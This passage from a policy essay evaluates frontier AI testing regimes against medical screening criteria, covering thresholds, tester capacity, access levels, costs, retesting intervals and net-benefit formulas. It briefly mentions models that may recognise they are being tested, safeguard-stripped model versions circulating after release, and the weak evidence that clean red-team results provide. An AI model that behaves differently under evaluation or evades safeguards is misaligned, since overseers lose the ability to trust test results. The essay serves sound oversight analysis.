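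A single threshold for all participating companies is closer to an agreed policy than anything the developers have produced. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on it. But other governments, researchers and the public cannot judge whether the threshold is set at the right level, and early access does not oblige anyone to add safeguards or delay a release.

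The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, carry out independent assessments. It also calls for the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make mistakes easier to catch, but they would require more time and staff, and the threshold would remain secret.

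The government has also acted without a published threshold, for example when it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. The government and Anthropic could have agreed on a policy beforehand for whether a successful bypass of a model's safeguards justified withdrawing it.

### Verdicts on the policy

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
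|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Failed | Met for closed models at the lower threshold; otherwise failed | Failed |
| Objectives defined at the outset | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Leading developers of closed models describe the lower threshold for biological weapons in similar terms, and they add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b showed that this agreement does not extend to open-weight models.

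For cyberattack, Anthropic has no formal threshold, OpenAI has its own, and the American government's is secret. Publicly describing the abilities that the classified test measures would help developers and other governments agree on a threshold, even if the test questions stayed secret. For loss of control, the three companies' thresholds for automated research differ in the speed-up they require, the baseline they measure it against and the action they trigger.

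Developers state the general aim of preventing catastrophic harm before they test a model. But a screening objective is well enough defined only if someone can later check whether the programme achieved it, and none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied came close to defining a tolerable level of risk. To meet the criterion, a developer could state the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept, and keep to that figure when it gets the next model's results.

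## Are there enough testers, and is the cost in proportion?

A threshold is of little use without people who can test models against it, confirm doubtful results and act on them. Wilson and Jungner thought this capacity mattered more in larger screening schemes. Before a country offered cervical smears to all women at risk, it had to make sure that those with abnormal smears could get a definite diagnosis and treatment. The cost also had to be in proportion to what the country could spend on medical care.

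The 2008 criteria add that a programme should integrate education, testing, clinical services and management. In lecture slides, Andermann makes the laboratory responsible for the test's validity, clinical services for invitations, explanations and follow-up, and management for overseeing resources and outcomes. For AI models, the equivalent of clinical services is applying safeguards and repairing whatever the model could attack.

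### Who can test a frontier model?

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They have the model first, know how they trained it, and can keep testing until the day of release. Other testers depend on them for early access.

The main public tester in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All five agreements allow tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Decoder's *US government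 now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers were supplying versions with weaker safeguards.

The centre does this on little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

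The US centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left in April after four days, reportedly under pressure, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in as director in November. It also puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies that the UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year. Even that budget does not guarantee access to models, since the British institute did not test at least one Anthropic model.

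The private groups include METR and Apollo Research. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and also carried out the outside assessments of Anthropic's research. One organisation doing so much of this work suggests that few groups have both the skills and the developers' trust.

More testers may be available in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists names several federally funded research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities. Hiring them would probably be quicker than building a new institute.

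Elsewhere, many countries have rules but few people to test models against them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information through August 2026. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% (at most nine countries) had such arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits, which depend more directly on specialist teams and sustained funding. Only seven had them for the resources and organisation needed to carry out their policies. The group warns against reading the results as a ranking, and a country that tests models in secret could score too low, but most governments in the sample would apparently have to rely on tests run by others.

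### How much time and access do outsiders get?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long. In a week, testers can run their existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually cannot design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong.

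What testers may see and do matters as much as time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | The basics, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
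| AL2 | Also train it further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | More detail, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Nearly everything relevant, including full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The second level can make rare behaviour much easier to find. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of three words, and the model gives each a probability of 5% given the words before it. The model will produce that answer about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05<sup>3</sup>). A tester who sees only answers might need thousands of attempts to notice it, but one who sees the probabilities can calculate the risk directly. This works less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in a great many ways.

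Even a version of the model without its refusals, like the one Anthropic gave outside evaluators of Mythos 5.1, counts as the most basic kind of access in this scheme. Developers have reasons to be cautious about offering more. A skilled tester may be able to work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities, and a group that tests for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising testers takes staff time, and a developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the version it releases is no longer the one being tested.

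Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit. They acknowledge that some of the more advanced technical tools are still cumbersome. Their three levels are a proposal derived partly from the wording of the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A common scale would at least let readers of a system card see how thorough an outside test could have been.

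### Whom do the testers answer to?

A tester who cannot report a bad result adds little to a country's testing facilities, so independence matters even though it is not one of the twenty criteria. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on developers' own tests or on outside testers the developers choose. Those outside testers have a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract.

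An accord that the White House and six companies signed in September 2026 does not solve this problem. In December the six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor safety by the same date, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company can keep its promise about auditors just by signing a contract.

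The Federation instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies and assign auditors to them. An auditor could then report bad results without losing future work. But the fee scheme would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out of it.

Government testers don't need developers' money, but they can come under political pressure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally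 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and it plainly needs the money. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August Congress began asking why. Regular publication would be a useful safeguard whoever the staff report to, because outsiders could compare the centre's findings with those of other testers. American car-safety officials already publish their crash-test data.

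Outside testers also depend on developers' employees, who know where a model's problems are likely to be. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

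These statements do not settle which account is right, since a company that alleges a leak may be punishing a real one or objecting to an unwelcome conversation. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, outside testing is harmed whoever was right, because cautious employees will tell evaluators less. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing with evaluators beforehand, in writing, on what staff may discuss.

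### What do the tests cost?

Developers seldom publish what they spend on testing, but public budgets and trial designs give a rough idea. A trial large enough to detect whether a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory would need about 500 people. If each had the $50,000 budget that Righetti imagined for his ideal trial, the total would be $25 million, before the organisers' own costs.

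Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported from a securities filing, or about $7.7 million an hour. The table compares some costs with that rate:

| Item | Cost | Time Anthropic took to earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, one year | $10 million | 1.3 hours |
| Trial with 500 novices | $25 million | 3.2 hours |
| British institute, one year | About $80 million | 10 hours |
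| Anthropic's credits for defenders in Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | 13 hours |

Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter despite its revenue. But it also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The two institutes' combined yearly budgets equal about 0.01% of that sum. By comparison, medical screening such as the nine tests in Cortland County can look very expensive.

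Lack of money in the industry is therefore a poor excuse for weak testing. Experienced testers and time to test before release are harder to find than money, although better public funding would help governments compete for testers.

### Follow-up, delay and blocked users

A test often costs less than the work around it. Andermann and colleagues warned that genetic tests might be cheap, but that the education, counselling, treatment and follow-up around them were likely to cost far more. Wilson and Jungner also expected screening to increase doctors' total work, at least at first. In a Baltimore survey, 32% of the people screened had at least one "major" abnormality. When doctors in San Francisco screened dockworkers in 1951, they made new diagnoses in 19%, and in 14% in a second round ten years later.

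The same pattern holds in cybersecurity. The credits Anthropic offered to defenders had a face value of up to ten times the American centre's yearly budget, though they cost Anthropic less than that to provide. Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of the remaining work, so AI developers' accounts leave out a good part of the cost.

Delay can cost a developer more than the tests do. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At the third quarter's revenue rate, holding the model back for four weeks would reduce revenue by about $500 million, more than five times the combined yearly budgets of the two institutes. The company would not lose all of this, because some customers would buy later. It could also shorten the delay by letting outsiders test while it finishes its own tests. Delay affects users too, particularly defenders who are waiting for a better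 tool.

Safeguards also burden the people they wrongly restrict. If 100 of 10 million requests about biology were malicious, a classifier that caught 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the others would stop 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If each wrong block wasted $5 of a researcher's time, the total would be about $500,000, or roughly $5,300 for every malicious request stopped.

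That burden is small if even one of those requests could have contributed to an epidemic. The same error rate is harder to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers. All these figures are invented, but developers could use their records to publish how often their classifiers block harmless requests and how much time the affected users lose.

For biological weapons, even a high estimate of the total cost looks small next to the possible harm. Testing, safeguards and delays that cost $1 billion a year would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic costing $10 trillion by 0.01 percentage points.

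### Do the parts work together?

Within a company, testers and the people who act on their findings can work together well. When testers at Anthropic or OpenAI find a dangerous capability, colleagues under the same management can adjust the safeguards or postpone the release.

Connections between organisations are weak. CAISSI's findings do not bind developers, and maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. Of the 24 countries assessed, only six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and only seven had them for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. When a tester in one country finds a problem, testers elsewhere may therefore hear about it late or not at all.

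### Verdicts on facilities and cost

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities for testing and treatment | Met for testing; failed for follow-up | Failed | Failed |
| Cost in proportion | Cannot yet be assessed | Met | Cannot yet be assessed |
| Integrated programme | Failed | Met within leading developers of closed models; otherwise failed | Failed |

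Several organisations can test a model's hacking ability and confirm the result, but the people who repair the flaws it finds cannot keep up. For biological weapons, testers lack a practical way to confirm a result because uplift trials are too slow. For loss of control, a few outside groups do much of the independent testing, and a week is too short to look for rare behaviour in a model that may recognise the tests.

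The tests are cheap for all three dangers, but the principle also includes the cost of treatment. Nobody has added up what treatment for cyberattack costs maintainers and blocked defenders. Loss of control has no proven treatment, so its cost can't yet be estimated.

More money would help most if spent on follow-up. For example, developers could fund software maintainers to fix the flaws their models find, and keep a team of laboratory volunteers under contract so that an uplift trial could start as soon as a new model was ready.

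## Which models are tested, and how often?

More testers and money would achieve little if the most dangerous models were never tested. A cervical screening programme invites women within a set age range every few years, but nobody has settled which AI models to test or when.

Wilson and Jungner's last principle is that case-finding should be a continuing process, not a "once and for all" project. The 2008 criteria add that screening should have a defined target population and promote equity and access. For AI, this means that all developers' frontier models undergo comparable tests.

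### Choosing the models

Lawmakers have mostly selected models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test it and reduce the risks. The European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable, and a developer can argue that its model should not count.

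California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer's revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). At that time, analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators had narrowed the law to meet objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding all models below the compute threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

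A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before anyone can test it, so the developer can prepare. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the proxy gets worse with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be matched with 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years. Developers could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching even the European threshold. Spending on computing also keeps growing, so the same threshold may cover more models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

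California tries to keep its definitions current by reviewing them every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the state's technology department has to consider, including whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which at present they often can't. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some critics fear a "regulatory cliff", because a company just below a threshold escapes most of the duties.

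Selecting models by measured capability would target the danger more directly. The US government does this for hacking, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the executive order contains no public definition of a "covered frontier model". This approach is also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Doctors solve this problem by giving everyone a cheap first test, then giving a thorough one to those it flags. Similarly, every AI model above a low compute threshold could get a short capability test to determine whether it needs weeks of further work.

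### Four cases

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters in use for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. Kimi K3, on which Moonshot based K3.1 Pro, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo uses 55 billion of 1.1 trillion, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports. The rule gives the amount of training text at which each model would cross each line:

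| Model | Tokens to reach the EU line | Tokens to reach California's line |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Ergo | 30 trillion | 303 trillion |

Developers trained several large 2025 models on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If K3 and Ergo used similar amounts, K3 is probably above the European threshold, Ergo could be on either side, and both are far below California's. Post-training, the refinement after the first round of training, could change these estimates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training. Even so, California's main duties may well not apply to one of the strongest open-weight models.

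The public record of testing before release is uneven:

| Model | Documented testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws |
| Mistral Large 4 | Apparently none published |
| Amazon's Ergo | Amazon's policy requires it; the benchmark table in the launch announcement has no such results |
| Models in internal use only | Depends on the developer |

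Moonshot's test of K3.1 Pro is more than many open-weight developers disclose, but it covers only one of the three dangers.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may have received unpublished test results.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to release a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Amazon has published risk assessments before, such as *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, which covers weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The benchmarks in Amazon's announcement of Ergo (2026) cover coding, science and professional work. Amazon may also have tested Ergo for the critical risks, but the announcement does not report the results. Cornelißen noted that versions of Ergo with the safeguards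 bypassed were already circulating one day after the release. The licence forbids this, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

A model used only inside the company that developed it is the easiest to overlook because it may have no system card. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. Stelling and colleagues note that the frameworks required by California's law must also cover internal use. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, already had rules for this. Internal models matter most for the risk of loss of control, because they can do harm before release.

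Even when a law has a clear threshold, it can be uncertain which companies the law covers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

### Healthy volunteers

People who accept an invitation to screening tend to be healthier than those who ignore it. For instance, they are more likely to exercise and less likely to smoke. This healthy-volunteer effect can make useless screening look good. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people who attend die of a disease, compared with 8 in 1,000 who stay away. Screening seems to prevent three deaths per 1,000, but the two groups' risk may have differed by that much before anyone was tested. The Quebec neuroblastoma study avoided this problem by comparing all the children who were offered the test with children elsewhere.

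Most testing of AI models is voluntary, so the same effect is likely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. No Chinese company was on the list, and neither was Mistral. The list is an imperfect guide to who tests, since Moonshot was not on it but later tested K3.1 Pro for hacking. Stelling and colleagues gave the listed companies' policies scores of 8% to 34%, which suggests that some volunteers are more careful than others.

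The analogy fails in one respect, because the companies that volunteer also make the most capable models, so their models are not the "healthiest". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, gives an idea of the difference. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the American models gained the most dangerous kind of control over the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

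But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Developers who volunteer for testing therefore seem to have more dangerous models and better safeguards than those who don't. A public record made up mainly of their results would overstate what the average model can do and understate how easily an attacker can use it.

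One developer's precautions also achieve less when others don't match them, because an attacker can download a different model. Moonshot's removal of hacking material brought K3.1 Pro down to 81% on its exploitation test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

Governments can partly correct for this. Patients can avoid screening, but anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model once it is public. The British and American centres tested K3 even earlier. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service and four days before its weights were due. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they looked only at hacking. Four days is still enough time to warn defenders,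 and perhaps to ask a developer to delay the release.

### Why results age

A model's parameters stay the same after release unless someone trains it further, but what people can do with it changes. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Four kinds of change matter most:

- **Tools.** A model that could only write about an attack may be able to carry it out once it has a browser, a code editor and access to a network.
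- **Prompts.** Users discover instructions that bring out abilities the testers missed.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training can add a skill or remove a refusal.
- **Computing power at use.** A model that may work through more intermediate steps, or try more often, solves harder problems.

Repeated attempts at an attack get cheaper even if nobody improves the model. Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold yearly fall in costs, at which rate a budget that covers five attempts would cover 65 a year later. For an attack that works in 1% of attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 5% to 48%.

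Stelling and colleagues observe that safeguards may also need updating when new tools and methods of attack appear, even if the model's capabilities have not changed.

A reassuring test result can go out of date within months, as happened with Kimi K3. On Moonshot's exploitation test, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Ninety-nine days after K3's launch, K3.1 Pro, the same model with more post-training, solved 81%. The British and American finding that K3 was well behind the frontier was probably correct in July, but by late October it was a poor guide to what anyone could soon download from Moonshot.

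### When is the next test due?

Suppose a test finds that a model's capability is below the threshold by a factor *m*, the safety margin, and that capability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. It reaches the threshold when this equals *m*, so the next test is due within

*t* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) months.

With *d* = 4 and *m* = 2, that is four months. Other values give the following intervals, in months:

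| Capability doubles every | Margin of 1.5 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 | Margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Four months is a plausible doubling time for the length of programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete. Bengio and colleagues write that this length grew within a year from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. Tripling in a year means doubling about every 7.6 months. If progress has since become twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks, the doubling time is now about 3.8 months.

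The doubling time can be much shorter for a particular skill. A success rate cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100%, so the odds of success are a better measure, and the British and American centres use them in their index of hacking ability. On Moonshot's test, K3's odds were 1 to 2 and K3.1 Pro's were about 4.3 to 1, an 8.5-fold increase, or one doubling every 32 days. At this pace, even an eightfold margin would have run out just before K3.1 Pro appeared. Two models and one test are weak evidence for a trend, but they show why one testing interval will not suit every danger.

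The formula gives the latest date for testing, and there are two reasons to test earlier. First, testing and preparing safeguards take time. If they take a month, the four-month interval shrinks to three. Second, tests tend to understate ability. If a model is 1.5 times as capable as it appeared, an apparent margin of 2 is actually 1.33, and the threshold is 1.7 months away.

A developer could also fix the interval and ask how large the margin must be, which is 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. This makes it possible to compare existing rules, again assuming a doubling every four months:

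| Rule | Interval | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| California: summaries of risk assessments for internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 1.7 |
| EU Code of Practice: updated reports on a developer's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | 2.8 |
| California: review of the developer's framework | 12 months | 8 |

These rules require reports or reviews, and a report need not include a new test. One of the EU's exceptions applies when a model's capabilities have not changed, but a developer can hardly know that without testing the model. In 2024, Anthropic switched from quarterly to half-yearly full assessments, which raised the margin it needed from 1.7 to 2.8 shortly before progress sped up.

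Other rules depend on events. California requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model. Amazon tests its models again before major updates that could raise their capabilities. These rules cover changes the developer makes, but not better tools or prompts that other people invent. A sensible schedule would combine the two approaches, with tests after every major change or when the interval runs out, whichever comes first.

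Tests run after an open-weight model is released can warn defenders, but the developer can no longer act on the results. The margin at release must therefore last until defences catch up. If that takes two years and capability doubles every eight months, the model must be eight times below the threshold at release. If capability doubles every four months, it must be 64 times below. Outsiders may not be able to improve a fixed model that fast for two years, so 64 is probably too strict, but a twofold margin is clearly too small.

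### Verdicts on coverage and frequency

| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined target population | Met on paper in the EU and California; otherwise failed | Met on paper in the EU and California; otherwise failed | Met on paper in California; otherwise failed |
| Equity and access | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Continuing case-finding | Met for leading developers' new models; failed after release | Met for leading developers' new models; failed after release | Met where developers monitor models in use; otherwise failed |

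The EU and California both define precisely which models their rules cover, but their compute thresholds differ tenfold, so they cover different sets of models. For loss of control, only California's definition matters, because the EU rules largely exclude models in internal use.

Testing is not equitable for any of the three dangers, because how thoroughly a model is tested depends on who made it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 underwent weeks of tests in several fields, while the published tests of K3.1 Pro cover one field and there are apparently no published tests of Mistral Large 4 in any of them.

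Leading developers release new models every few months and test each one, so in practice the intervals between tests are short. Older models remain in use with no fixed date for their next test. Monitoring for bad tendencies is more continuous, but it ends when someone downloads a model and runs it independently.

Government testers could improve all three verdicts by running a standard set of tests on every notable open-weight model within days of its launch, and repeating the tests every few months with the latest tools. The testers would not need the developer's permission, and the results would show how fast each capability is doubling.

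## Does testing before release prevent more harm than it causes?

Testing more models more often is an improvement only if the testing does more good than harm. Under three of the 2008 criteria, there should be scientific evidence that a screening programme is effective, its organisers should plan its evaluation from the outset, and its overall benefits should outweigh the harm. WHO quotes the screening specialists Raffle and Gray, who wrote that "all screening programmes do harm" and that only some also do good.

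It is hard to weigh the harm that testing prevents against the harm it causes, even with excellent evidence. Evans and colleagues recount that breast screening has been studied in ten randomised trials with more than 600,000 women, and experts still disagree about it. By a British estimate that WHO cites, inviting 1,000 women for screening every three years between the ages of 50 and 70 prevents four deaths from breast cancer and leads to 13 overdiagnoses. A Belgian estimate for women in their fifties is three deaths prevented and three overdiagnoses. Trials cannot settle how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to save one life, because that is a value judgement. AI testing requires a similar judgement, and there are no comparable trials to inform it.

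### Why finding dangers is not enough

A screening programme can find many cases without helping anyone. More testing for thyroid cancer in Italy led doctors to find many more cases, but WHO reports that the death rate did not change. Most of the additional cancers were probably harmless. Likewise, detecting many dangerous models does not prove that testing prevents harm.

Survival after diagnosis can also mislead because of lead-time bias. Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him at 70 whatever doctors do. He survives for three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, and for six if a screening test finds it at 64. Among patients like him, screening raises five-year survival from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life.

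The same bias could arise in AI testing. Suppose criminals will start using a hacking skill in December, whatever the developer does. A test that detects the skill in October gives two months' warning, and one that detects it in June gives six. The developer could truthfully report three times as much warning, even though the same attacks still happen. AI researchers could avoid this bias by counting attacks, or by measuring the time from the end of a model's training to the first attack, much as the Australian specialist measured survival from birth.

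Length-time bias, which favours slow-growing tumours, can be just as misleading. Suppose 200 people get a tumour. Half the tumours are slow, and a test can find them for two years before symptoms appear. The other half are fast, and a test can find them for only about ten weeks. Slow tumours kill 10% of patients, fast ones kill 90%, and treatment makes no difference. A test every two years then gives these results:

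| How doctors find the tumour | Slow | Fast | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 100 | 10 | 19 | 17% |
| Symptoms | 0 | 90 | 81 | 90% |

Screening looks like a lifesaver, but 100 people die with or without it.

Some dangers of AI models also develop slowly. Models' knowledge of virology grew over several generations, so testers had many chances to notice it and developers had time to prepare. A danger that appears suddenly, as hacking skill did in Kimi K3.1 Pro after a few months of further training, may do harm before the next test. The dangers that testers catch in time will therefore mostly be slow ones, which developers and defenders might have handled anyway.

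### The net benefit of a test

The average benefit of testing a model, compared with releasing it untested and without extra safeguards, is

*p*·*Se*·*e*·*L* − [*p*·*Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]·*T* − *K* − *H*

where

- *p* is the prevalence of dangerous models
- *Se* and *Sp* are the test's sensitivity and specificity
- *e* is the share of the harm that treatment averts
- *L* is the expected loss from an untreated dangerous model
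- *T* is the cost of treating a flagged model
- *K* is the cost of the test
- *H* is the harm from the test itself and from false reassurance.

The first term is the harm that treatment prevents. The expression in square brackets is the share of models that the test flags, rightly or wrongly, all of which carry the burden of treatment.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Let *L* be 1,000, *T* 20, *K* 1 and *H* 0, all in the same unit. The test flags 13.5% of models, so treatment subtracts 2.7 per model tested from the benefit. If treatment averts 60% of the harm from the dangerous models flagged, the net benefit is 24 − 2.7 − 1 = 20.3. If it averts only 5%, the net benefit is 2 − 2.7 − 1 = −1.7, and it would be better not to test.

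These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Changing the quality of the test shows how much depends on treatment:

| Test | Net benefit if treatment averts 60% | Net benefit if treatment averts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 40%, specificity 90% | +8.7 | −2.3 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | +20.3 | −1.7 |
| Perfect | +28.0 | +0.5 |

A poor test with a good treatment does far more good than a perfect test with a poor treatment. With the original test, treatment has to avert at least 9.25% of the harm for testing to prevent as much harm as it causes. Classifiers and restricted access may well achieve that for closed models. For open-weight models, testing may cause more harm than it prevents unless a bad result persuades the developer to keep the weights private.

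False alarms matter less if they are easy to resolve. In the lung cancer trial that compared CT scans with X-rays, three fewer people died for every 1,000 heavy smokers screened, while 233 had a false alarm. Many smokers would accept that trade-off if the follow-up is usually just another scan.

A developer could also skip the test and apply safeguards to every model. In the example with the better treatment, the net benefit would be 30 − 20 = +10, about half the benefit of testing. But if more than about 13% of models are dangerous, safeguarding every model is better than testing, because the dangerous models that the test misses do more harm than the unnecessary safeguards.

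### False reassurance

The example set *H* at zero, which is too optimistic. Some of the harm comes from accidents such as those of July 2026, and some from trusting a clean result too much. A developer with a clean result may monitor the model less, give it more access to its own systems, or publish its weights. WHO notes that missed cases can also make the public lose trust in a screening programme and lead to lawsuits.

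In the example, 1% of all models are dangerous and pass the test. If misplaced confidence doubles the loss each one causes, *H* is 10, and the net benefit falls from 20.3 to 10.3. With the weaker treatment, it falls from −1.7 to −11.7.

How much confidence does a clean result deserve? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities, that a model gives harmful answers at a rate *q* or at half that rate. If *n* prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate change by a factor of

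[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

AdvBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, the effect of a clean result depends heavily on how common the fault would be:

| Higher rate of harmful answers | A clean result divides the odds of that rate by |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 |

A clean test result is strong evidence that a model lacks a common fault, but almost no evidence that it lacks a rare one. If a fault appears in fewer than about 1 in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the model has it. Kaur examined eight collections of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

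When a fault is rare, a single harmful answer is more informative than a clean result, because it nearly doubles the odds that the higher rate is the true one. For common faults, a single harmful answer can even be reassuring. At a rate of 1 in 100, testers should see about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower.

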